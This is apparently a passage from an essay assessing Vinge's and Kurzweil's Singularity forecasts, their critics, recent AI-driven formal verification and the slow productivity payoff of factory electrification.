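In 1993 Vinge described the alternative to his forecast in a parenthesis and part of a paragraph. He developed it over the next decade or so, although he still considered a Singularity more likely. In his 2003 annotations to the essay, he wrote that he had left out the strongest argument against a Singularity, which was that engineers might build hardware as powerful as a brain and still be unable to organise its parts into anything superhuman. In that scenario, people would attempt larger and larger software projects that software engineering could not handle. Programmers would also fail to learn how to "teach" machines or grow them as an embryo grows, so they would still have to design every part themselves.

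### Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law

Vinge summed up this future in a half-joking law. The greatest possible effectiveness of a software system, E, rises in proportion to the logarithm of the power of its hardware, H:

E = k × log₁₀(H)

Every tenfold gain in hardware adds the same amount, k, to the software's effectiveness. If k is 1, hardware a million times more powerful than some baseline gives an effectiveness of 6. Another millionfold gain raises it to 12, a third to 18 and a fourth to 24. The second gain doubles the effectiveness, but the third raises it by only half and the fourth by a third. If hardware doubles every two years, each millionfold gain takes about 40 years, and the software improves by the same small amount every year.

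The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had made a gloomier complaint in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*. He saw a "reverse Moore's Law", in which software becomes slower and more bloated until it uses up the gains from faster hardware. He admitted that this was not entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved.

Vinge did not define "effectiveness", and the law means little without a unit. Chess programs have gained very roughly 60 rating points each time their computers doubled in speed, so they obey a logarithmic law. They still became superhuman. A millionfold gain in speed is 20 doublings, or about 1,200 points, which is more than the gap between a good club player and the world champion. By other measures, the law fails altogether. For example, METR's time horizons have been growing by a multiple each year, while the law predicts growth by a roughly fixed number of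 minutes.

### Four futures for programmers

In a talk to USENIX, an association of computer engineers, Vinge (2005) advised his audience not to trust any single extrapolation and described four possible futures instead. Three of them correspond to things that can happen to an exponential curve.

In "The Machines Stop", hardware improves exponentially and then collapses, leaving no computers and no programmers. Vinge doubted that software would cause a complete collapse as long as people used many different programs. He worried more about semiconductor chips, because certain chips are so alike that one event, such as an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, could disable a great many of them. Chips had also spread into most manufactured goods because they made those goods so cheap. He thought people happily ignore a catastrophic risk when nobody can put a number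 on it and the risky behaviour keeps bringing greater rewards. One of his remedies was to encourage hobbyists who build things without semiconductors, because they might save civilisation even though they would not save many lives.

In "Legacy Software Forever", hardware levels off, either because its designers run out of ideas or because programmers cannot manage complexity above a certain limit. Programmers then spend their careers digging through old code or reinventing it. The third future is the Singularity, in which hardware keeps improving long enough for people to create their successors. Vinge thought this the most likely non-disastrous future.

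The fourth scenario, "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement", has no hardware curve of its own. It requires hardware to improve for only a few more years, while software improves spectacularly and for malign purposes. Governments could then use computers in everyday objects to watch for offences everywhere. Vinge added that nothing about this world would be mysterious, so people could foresee it, unlike a Singularity.

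### The Age of Failed Dreams

Two years later, Vinge (2007) spoke at the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that promotes very long-term thinking. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* described how a software failure could bring hardware to a halt. He called the period the "Age of Failed Dreams".

The scenario starts with projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware and fail so badly that they have to be abandoned. Automation makes some failures worse. Human air traffic controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could send a dozen to the same point at once. Customers stop asking for faster chips that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down and Moore's Law ends, although no physical barrier is in sight. Research on materials then stagnates, partly because scientists no longer get better computers. Simple,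 regular hardware such as data storage keeps improving longest. People end up with superb entertainment and very large databases but no software to exploit the data, and in 2040 ageing nerds in retirement homes are asking where the Singularity is.

The unused databases resemble the glut of riches in Vinge's 1993 essay, but here the glut can end because manufacturers stop improving what customers cannot absorb. In the 1993 essay, the obstacle was designing better hardware rather than selling it.

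### Edelson's law

Vinge credited another law to Steve Edelson, and warned that he might have muddled it. In the 2005 version, if knowledge grows exponentially, so does the number of inventions that people could make but don't. By 2007 the law was about "important insights", and Vinge blamed the missed ones on the speed of progress and "the failure of merely human minds to keep up".

Many insights come from combining things that different people already know. A thousand facts make about 500,000 pairs, and two thousand make about two million. If researchers can also check twice as many pairs, the share they check still falls by half. The information scientist Don Swanson found a missed combination in 1986. Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, tend to have more viscous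 blood. Anyone could have read both sets, but nobody had published the idea that fish oil might help these patients.

Edelson's law is a claim that researchers themselves fail to absorb and use what is known. Vinge thought slower progress might let people catch up, though he suspected that biologists would keep filling their databases faster than anyone could analyse them.

As worded, though, the law does not show that anyone is falling behind. Suppose the number of possible insights grows by 5% a year and people always make 90% of them. The number of missed insights then grows exponentially too, but the missed share stays at 10%. Vinge's explanation requires that share to rise. Nobody can measure it, because nobody has a list of the missed insights.

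### Three paths after the failure

Vinge also asked what might happen over the next tens of thousands of years without a Singularity. He compared three paths but gave no percentages.

He called the first "A Return to MADness", after mutually assured destruction, in which each side deters a nuclear attack by threatening to destroy the attacker. According to the account of the talk in the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), environmental stress drives countries back into nuclear confrontation. They fight a nuclear war in one "bad afternoon", and the survivors gradually die out. Vinge considered a return to such confrontation very plausible. He thought fear of nuclear terrorism had made people forget how dangerous the years from 1970 to 1990 had been.

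In "The Golden Age", the population falls peacefully to about three billion, and education and good communication help people govern themselves wisely. Vinge compared this to Stent's golden age, except that in Vinge's version people would still have thousands of years of work to do on the insights that Edelson's law had left behind. He wanted research into longer, healthier lives, because people who might still be alive in 500 years have a personal reason to care about that future.

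"The Wheel of Time" is a series of disasters and recoveries. Vinge feared that it was much more plausible than the Golden Age, and the Long Now Foundation reports that he thought it the most probable of the three. Archaeologists and people who recover useful programs from old software would be its heroes. He admitted that we know almost nothing about such cycles, except that the worst could kill everyone. We have only one civilisation to observe and cannot learn from the mistakes of others, which was one reason he wanted self-sufficient settlements away from Earth.

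### Projects kept failing, but demand kept rising

Vinge could point to real failures in 2007. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why Software Fails*, the US Federal Aviation Administration began looking into a new air traffic control system in 1981 and gave up in 1994, after spending more than $2.6 billion.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. The median project cost about as much as estimated, but the mean was 1.8 times the estimate because a few projects went enormously over budget. In the most extreme case, a project budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000. The paper's fitted curve implies that, of the projects that cost at least twice their estimate, about one in 20 reached twenty times the estimate. This would almost never happen if overruns followed a normal distribution.

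Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the extreme cases come from links between components. A problem in one part forces changes in the parts that depend on it, and those changes cause further problems. This is close to Vinge's worry about complexity, but he expected more and more spectacular failures, and the size of the overruns did not change significantly over the 13 years. The evidence is incomplete because the data exclude cancelled projects, which are the kind of failure he described. Also, only 29 of the 367 companies the researchers approached agreed to take part, and those may be better run than the rest.

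Projects did not become much more successful either. IEEE Spectrum's *Trillions Spent and Big Software Projects Are Still Failing* (2025) reports no marked improvement in twenty years, during which yearly global IT spending rose from $1.7 trillion to $5.6 trillion after inflation. Events departed from Vinge's scenario at this point. Organisations kept failing at large projects but still bought more technology, presumably because enough other projects paid off. Neural networks then gave companies a use for almost any amount of hardware.

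Training also removed much of the design work that Vinge thought might be too hard for programmers, and trained systems can organise very large structures themselves. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a multi-year effort to write such a proof.

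Many large projects lack the exact goal that a proof has. Vinge called the worst of them "Mongo Projects". Customers want them badly and are sure they will recognise success, but cannot say precisely what they want. The new health record system at the US Department of Veterans Affairs looks like one. *‘I’m not here to declare victory’* (Will, 2026) reports that the department and its supplier, Oracle, told senators in November that the price had to change because the size, scope, timeline and product had all changed.

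The 2025 article in IEEE Spectrum argued that AI tools would not rescue large projects soon, because so much depends on conflicting aims and office politics. AI has since become much better at programming, but that does not settle what a hospital's staff and managers want.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

The other extreme, for Vinge, was software that people can mathematically prove correct. He thought people should write such software wherever they could, but guessed in 2005 that it would remain limited to "extremely-constrained applications". A proof can cover more cases than anyone could test, since an input of just 100 bytes has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible values.

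The guess held for about twenty years, largely because proofs took so much work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work for seL4, the core of a small operating system, at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Kleppmann expected AI to change this. If a language model writes a nonsensical proof, the program that checks it will reject it, and the model can try again.

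In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that the test programs would exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on every input under 64 megabytes.

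The guarantee covers only 239 entry points, and the libraries may have other bugs. It also assumes a program that does one thing at a time, on a RISC-V chip, under a simplified model of Linux. Claude had to fix bugs in some libraries before it could prove anything about them, and it failed to find proofs for some other targets.

A program can also be wrong without crashing, as when a payment program credits the wrong account and then exits normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such errors as violations of the implicit rules a program should follow, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect.

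Other teams have gone beyond some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete program for x86 chips, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal. One of them, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read older messages. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that describe the chip and state what the code should do, so a mistake in those lines could make a valid proof misleading.

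Vinge's guess now looks too pessimistic, because popular libraries and a messaging protocol are not extremely constrained applications. But someone still has to state exactly what the software should do. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that this work has become the bottleneck as proofs have become easier to produce. In a Mongo Project, people may discover what they want only after using the system for a while, and easier proofs do not shorten that process.

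### Dangers that do not depend on AI failing

In Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, programmers never find a way around software complexity. The success of trained systems refutes that part of the scenario. Several of the other dangers he described remain, and some grow as AI improves.

Dependence on semiconductors becomes more dangerous if AI takes over more work and people forget how to do it. Vinge worried mainly about chips failing in use, but their manufacture is also a risk because one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, largely in Taiwan. The variety of software reassured him, but it offers less protection if thousands of companies build their products on the same few AI models, because a flaw in one model could affect every product built on it.

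Better AI also makes universal law enforcement easier. In 2005 a government could install millions of cameras but could not hire enough people to watch them. AI can now analyse the recordings. Nuclear war also remains possible. Advanced AI might relieve the environmental stress in Vinge's scenario, but countries would still have nuclear weapons.

AI could either slow or speed up the growth in missed insights that Edelson's law describes. A system that reads every medical journal could find many more connections like Swanson's. But it would also make discoveries of its own, each of which could combine with everything already known, and doctors would still have to find out which of the suggested treatments work.

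## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Vinge advised engineers not to trust any single extrapolation. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had built machines that read print aloud and recognise speech, thought one extrapolation was reliable enough to date the Singularity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that technology has always sped up in a regular way, and that most forecasters miss this because they expect the current pace to continue. He developed the argument in the best-selling *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and defended its dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

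### How one technology takes over from another

People use each generation of tools to make the next. Engineers design new chips on computers that contain the old ones, so better chips help them design still better ones sooner. Kurzweil thought that similar feedback had operated since life began. By his account, the first steps of evolution took billions of years, the development of early humans took millions, and major changes in technology now take a few years.

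He also wrote a simple model of the process for computing. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that people gain knowledge in proportion to the computing power they have. Knowledge then grows exponentially. He added that people spend more on computers as computers improve. If N is total spending,

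dW/dt = a × N × W

where a is a constant. The growth rate of knowledge is then aN, so if spending doubles every ten years, the growth rate does too. Kurzweil called this "double exponential" growth.

This model matches the case where r is 1 in the research equation from the section on Good. The feedback between better computers and better knowledge keeps growth steady but does not speed it up. All the acceleration comes from rising spending, which cannot grow faster than the whole economy forever.

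Kurzweil accepted that any single technology follows an S-curve and levels off. He argued that engineers then switch to another, which keeps the overall trend exponential. In computing he counted five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's Law describes only the fifth, and he expected it to end by 2019, with three-dimensional circuits taking over.

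### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known claim is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumed that the rate doubles every decade. If the first decade runs at twice the rate of 2000, the second at four times and the tenth at 1,024 times, the total is

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

This calculation applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years. Kurzweil's figures for the past are also inconsistent. The 2001 essay equates the whole twentieth century to 25 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, while *Reinventing humanity* equates it to 20.

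A larger problem is that nobody knows what a year of progress is. By Kurzweil's reckoning, the first 25 years of this century should have contained a hundred such years, or four times the progress of the twentieth century. That is believable for computing but not for much else. American life expectancy rose by about 30 years in the twentieth century and by about two between 2000 and 2024, and airliners fly no faster than they did in 1970.

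### A merger in 2045

Since an exponential curve never becomes infinite, Kurzweil needed another way to choose a date. In the 2005 book he calculated that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all human brains together. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on computers, each year's machines would have a billion times the power of all human brains, and he set the Singularity at 2045 for that reason. He could as easily have chosen a million times, which would make the date about ten years earlier if computing power doubles every year.

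Wladawsky-Berger (2015), a former IBM executive, repeats the claim that the machines of 2045 will be "infinitely more powerful" than all human intelligence. Kurzweil himself wrote, more modestly, that growth rates would stay finite and would only look infinite to people with today's brains.

Kurzweil also expected that in 2029 a machine would match human intelligence and pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges question a machine and some people by text and try to identify the machine.

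Vinge thought superhuman minds would end the human era and that nobody could see past their arrival. Kurzweil disagreed on both points. He expected people to merge with their machines, so that the new intelligence would still belong to human civilisation. He had once found it hard to look beyond that point, but after twenty years of thought he believed people can reason abstractly enough to say meaningful things about what follows.

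The merger is also Kurzweil's answer to the problem of absorption. He agreed that people with unaided brains would be unable to keep up with progress, so he proposed augmenting their brains. But people with unaided brains would first have to absorb the merger itself. Surgeons would have to learn to fit the devices, regulators to approve them, and millions of healthy people to want them, all at the ordinary human pace.

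### A century of cheaper computers

Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The computing speed that $1,000 could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001. The trend continued through several changes of technology, as his theory requires. The economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, also found that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014.

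Computing power has since fallen behind Kurzweil's curve. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card released in 2025, cost $2,000, or about $1,100 in 2001 dollars. It performs about 10¹⁴ ordinary calculations a second, a level the curve reached in 2016. Kurzweil, however, assumed a simpler kind of calculation suited to neural networks. Nvidia says the card performs about 3 × 10¹⁵ of its lowest-precision calculations a second, a level the curve reached in 2021. A delay of four years over a quarter of a century is small, but it will grow if computing power no longer doubles every year.

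In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist Theodore Modis argued that the whole sequence of technologies must level off too. A series of small S-curves can add up to a large one. Chemists, for example, discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries and then ran out of them. Modis and Kurzweil disagreed mainly about where the final limit is. Both accepted that there is one, but Kurzweil thought it was a couple of centuries away.

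Modis tried to estimate how much further a technology will grow once it starts to matter. He argued that a growing technology has little effect on society until it reaches about a tenth of its final size, so from then on it should grow only by a factor of about seven to fourteen. American oil production fitted this rule, but computing does not. Computers already mattered a great deal in 1990, and the computing power that $1,000 buys has since grown many thousandfold.

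His forecasts show how hard it is to predict where growth will stop. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold after 2012, but the largest graphics chips went from 7 billion transistors to 104 billion by 2024, a factor of 15. He was right that growth would slow, as the number doubled about every three years instead of every two. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off for a while at 33% of people, but it passed 60% within about ten years. He did better with AIDS. By fitting a curve to American deaths up to 1988, he correctly predicted that the disease would level off at slightly over 2% of all deaths in the mid-1990s, though many people feared far worse.

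### Twenty-eight milestones

Kurzweil's other main evidence was lists of turning points in the history of life and technology, with the turning points becoming more frequent towards the present. Modis had collected much of this data himself, and he described its faults. Of his 15 lists, only 12 were independent. One had no dates, so he added them, and another consisted of his own guesses. A third came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted for a class. Together the lists contained 302 events, which Modis grouped into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet.

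To measure change, Modis assumed that all milestones are equally important and that a milestone's importance equals the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone followed by another after 50 years therefore counts as ten times as much change as one followed by another after 500. The acceleration comes entirely from the spacing of the dates. Like Sandberg, Modis suspected that the acceleration might be an illusion of memory. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he doubted that anyone would think so in a thousand years.

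Modis fitted two curves to the milestones. The accelerating curve put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, followed by one every six days in 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. The S-curve put the next ones in 2033 and 2078. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported that none of the early predicted milestones had appeared. He suggested that the milestone due around 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

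If the release of ChatGPT in 2022 marks the AI milestone, neither curve predicted its timing well. It came 27 years after the previous milestone, which Modis dated to 1995, while the accelerating curve predicted a gap of 14 years and the S-curve 38. Other people could reasonably choose another date, or choose the smartphone or gene editing instead, so the milestones cannot settle whether change is speeding up.

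The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev (2022), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, found a remarkably simple formula for the same kind of data. If x is the number of years left before 2029, the number of milestones per year is

2.054 / x^1.003

This is a hyperbola, like von Foerster's population formula, and it means each gap between milestones is about half the time remaining. A thousand years before 2029, milestones should come about every 490 years. In December 2026, they should come about once a year, each as important as the industrial revolution.

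The formula explains 99.89% of the variation, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the dates cover billions of years, and on a logarithmic scale that long, an error of a factor of two hardly moves a point. The time left before 2029 is also roughly the sum of all the later gaps, so long gaps almost automatically go with long times left.

Korotayev (2023) treats 2029 as a turning point rather than a moment of infinite change, and argues that the slowdown began a few decades earlier. His clearest evidence is world population, whose growth rate has been falling since the 1960s. This supports a turning point in population growth but is much weaker evidence of one in technology, because people can have fewer children while AI research speeds up.

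### Fewer innovations per person

*A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) used a different list and came to the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval research centre, took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a reference book on the history of science and technology. He divided the number of events each year by the world's population, and a curve fitted to the results peaked in 1873. American patents per person peaked in 1916.

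Huebner took this as a sign that technology was approaching an economic limit, beyond which further inventions are possible but not worth their cost. He estimated that the world had reached 85% of this limit in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. These percentages depend on his assumption that innovation follows a bell curve, which always has a limit, so they aren't independent evidence that one exists.

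Huebner's result also depends on dividing the number of innovations by population. There were more innovations in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but the population grew faster. The total matters more for the pace of change because everyone can share an invention. Huebner's per-person rate shows how much harder it had become for an average person to contribute, which is consistent with Bloom's finding that ideas are getting harder to find.

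The patent figures have not held up. Reason's *Creative Accounting* points out that the rate had fallen by half by 1985 but was back to 75% of its peak in 1999. By 2019 it was well above the peak, although changes in patent law make the comparison unreliable. The list of events has more support. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?*, Michael Woodley found in 2012 that Huebner's index correlated at 0.865 with figures from another history of human achievement. This shows that historians agree about which events matter, but they may all tend to overlook recent ones.

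Huebner also considered whether people might be reaching the limits of the human brain rather than an economic limit, since they now receive far more information than they can process. He thought that, if so, AI could reverse the decline.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft who also founded an institute for brain science, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the date of 2045 in a 2011 article, "The Singularity Isn't Near". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these likely by 2045.

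Their main reason was what they called the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they usually find more complications and need more specialised knowledge. Each further step therefore takes longer, and faster computers do not remove this difficulty.

Kurzweil replied that the brain must be simpler than it looks. Without its repetition, the human genome contains about 50 million bytes of information, and he estimated that about half of that describes the brain. But a finished brain also depends on how cells grow and on what a person learns, so a short genome does not make the brain easy to understand. Kurzweil also argued that software was improving quickly, and in some fields faster than hardware.

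Allen and Greaves were right about brain science. Biologists mapped the connections among the 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986 and still cannot fully predict its behaviour. But the complexity brake did not stop engineers, who took the third route. They trained neural networks from scratch with little knowledge of how brains work, and they did not have to understand what they were building.

### Looking for the Singularity in economic statistics

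Nordhaus defined a Singularity as economic growth above 20% a year and asked what economists would see if one were approaching. The answer depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, above all labour. If replacement is difficult, the slowest-growing input eventually limits economic growth, however cheap computing becomes. If it is easy, computing takes over a growing share of production and growth speeds up. In his simulation, capital became 10% more productive every year and could replace labour fairly easily. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years.

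Nordhaus applied six tests to American data. Two were weakly positive, because capital's share of national income was rising and so was the share of information technology in the capital stock. The other four were negative or ambiguous; for example, productivity growth had slowed, and the capital stock was not growing faster than output. At the current rate, capital's share would not reach 80%, the level at which growth takes off in his simulation, until about 2100.

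Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that no Singularity was under way by 2014, when most of his data end. His projected date for a Singularity is less convincing because he extended slow trends in a straight line, which Kurzweil warned against. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth changes little for decades and then rises steeply, so his tests would not detect an approaching Singularity until late.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of his tests and adds others. On 1 July 2026, two of its 12 indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The researchers concluded that the evidence was not decisive. An indicator gives mild or strong evidence if it is in the top fifth of the range they would expect had its trend stopped in 2010. If the 12 indicators were unrelated, two or three would reach that level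 by chance, so six is suggestive. But the two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, had been rising since long before modern AI. Growth in output and productivity was still normal.

Kurzweil had expected the effect much sooner. In 2001 he wrote that the American economy could grow by more than 3.5% a year, with the rate itself rising, and that recessions would be shallow and short. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) finds that growth passed 3.5% in only two years between 2002 and 2024. The recession that began in 2007 was the deepest since the 1930s.

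In his 2024 book, Kurzweil replied that official figures miss the value of free products. He took the 35 minutes a day that American users spent on Facebook in 2020, valued them at the minimum wage, and got $287 billion. For all social media he suggested more than $1 trillion a year. This assumes that people could have been paid for every minute they spent scrolling, including time spent waiting in a queue or lying in bed. Even if he is right, $1 trillion is about 5% of the American economy. Spread over 15 years, it would add a third of a percentage point to yearly growth, which is far too little to make his forecast correct.

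### The forecasts so far

Kurzweil judged 86% of his forecasts for 2009 to be correct or essentially correct, but outside reviewers who read them more strictly scored them much lower. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* argues that his clearest successes were often unoriginal and that loopholes make many of his other forecasts almost impossible to disprove. The 2001 essay contains several forecasts that people can check.

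| Forecast in 2001 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A supercomputer as powerful as a brain (2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second) by 2010 | About two years late |
| The same power for $1,000 by about 2023 | Still short by a factor of at least six in 2025 |
| Computers that read and model documents by the 2010s | Roughly right, but a few years late |
| Moore's Law over by 2019 | Slower, but chips were still improving |
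| Faster economic growth and mild recessions | Wrong |
| Tiny robots that can scan a brain from inside by 2030 | No sign of them in 2026 |

Kurzweil's predictions were most accurate about computers and least accurate where progress depends on living bodies or the whole economy. In 2001 he made the impressive forecast that engineers would train neural networks on the world's literature, which is close to how companies now build language models. But he thought copying the brain's design was the more promising route.

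Kurzweil's most important forecast is human-level AI by 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test by then, with each of three judges interviewing each candidate for two hours. Machines have passed easier versions. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges held five-minute conversations with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to play a character. The judges picked the machine as the human 73% of the time. Two hours with a careful judge is much harder, partly because a machine must hide what it does better than people, so Kurzweil could lose the bet even if AI is extremely capable by 2029.

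As of December 2026, Kurzweil's date of 2029 looks plausible if "human-level" means doing most intellectual work as well as a skilled person. It falls between the AI Futures Project's forecasts and the much later dates of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and METR's measurements support the earlier end of that range. The date looks much less likely if the machine must also match people at physical work. Under either definition, it has held up far better than most experts expected in 2005.

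However, a correct date would only partly confirm his law. Cheap computing has arrived later than he forecast, and nobody has copied the brain. Companies compensated by spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train a single model. His equations allow for rising spending, but he could not have learned from them that training on text would work.

### A religious hope?

Many critics think the Singularity is a religious idea expressed in technical terms. The British philosopher John Gray, in *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), placed Kurzweil in a line of people who looked to science for an escape from death, including Victorian researchers who tried to contact the dead and Bolsheviks who hoped to abolish death. The idea also resembles Christian belief about the end of the world, in which a great change is near and believers will receive better bodies and escape death.

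A belief that comes from religious hope can still be true. The astronomer Johannes Kepler looked for God's design in the heavens and found the laws of planetary motion. A chart of computer prices is equally accurate whatever its author hopes for. Religious hope also cannot explain why people who fear superhuman AI, as Vinge did, expect it about as soon as Kurzweil does.

The charge is more useful for explaining what Kurzweil added to the trend. Cheaper computing does not imply that people will merge with machines, stay in charge of their civilisation or live indefinitely, yet he predicted all of these with similar confidence. The charge may also help explain his dates. He was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, an age he could hope to reach if medicine improved as he expected. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a large collection of AI forecasts and found no general pattern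 of forecasters placing great changes just within their own lifetimes, though people often suspect them of it. Kurzweil's age is therefore weak evidence against his date. It is a better reason to ask for separate evidence about immortality, since falling computer prices are not evidence that people can live indefinitely.

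## Factory electrification and AI: the time between invention and use

Kurzweil expected cheaper computing to speed up the whole economy within a few years. In his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer", the economic historian Paul David had already explained why that might take decades. The paper compared computers with electric motors, which brought factories little benefit until owners rearranged buildings, machines and work around them. If David was right, the pace of change depends more on how fast people absorb inventions than on the rate of invention.

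### From shafts to wires

Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* describes how a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine in a typical American factory of the 1880s. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, every machine in the room could stop. The machines also had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, even when the sequence of work called for a different layout.

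When manufacturers began to use electricity in the 1880s, they mostly replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. One motor in a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms. Later, many factories adopted "group drive", in which several smaller motors each turned a short shaft for a group of machines. Finally, "unit drive" gave each machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts.

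Unit drive removed the need for heavy overhead shafts, so builders could put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and repair one department without stopping the others. These changes mattered much more than cheaper power. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, cites estimates that energy made up only 0.5–3% of production costs, while moving materials accounted for over 20% of the average factory's wage bill.

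The table uses Devine's figures for American manufacturing. The last two columns are index numbers, with 1879 set at 100.

| Year | Electric share of power for machinery | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1909 and 1919 the electric share of factory power doubled, but output per hour rose by only 12% and output per unit of capital fell by 18%. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72% and output per unit of capital by 52%. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) combines labour and capital in one measure of productivity, which grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups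 of industries, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

David blamed the delay mainly on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). Group drive often made matters worse for a while, because owners paid for motors on top of the equipment they already had. Few architects and engineers knew how to design electric factories, and they had to learn by building them. The real price of power also fell slowly at first, by 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, compared with 10% a year between 1912 and 1920 (David, 2000, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*).

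Some delay would occur even if every factory gained the full benefit on the day it switched. If a new method spreads along a logistic curve, factories switch fastest at the halfway point. Because total cost falls as they switch, each later switch cuts it by a larger percentage, so productivity grows fastest slightly after halfway. For a method that halves costs, growth peaks when about 59% of production has switched. American factories passed 50% shortly before 1920, so the timing of the surge fits this arithmetic well.

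### How much was due to electricity?

*The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online guide to David's 1990 paper, reports that he could link about half of the acceleration in the 1920s to the growth in electric motors that drove machines. Mass immigration from Europe also ended, and David and Wright found that industrial wages rose by 50–70% relative to prices within a decade. Employers therefore had a strong reason to organise work better, with or without electricity.

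Evidence from abroad also suggests that electricity alone was not enough to raise productivity. Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general productivity gain from electric power. *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years* finds that American productivity grew even faster between 1929 and 1941 than in the 1920s, with transport, public utilities and distribution contributing more.

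*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) challenges David more directly. It compares industries that needed a lot of energy with those that needed little, both near early hydroelectric plants and further away. Output per worker rose soon after electricity arrived, and the gains lasted. In Damron's data on individual North Carolina factories, those that electrified also became more productive than those that did not.

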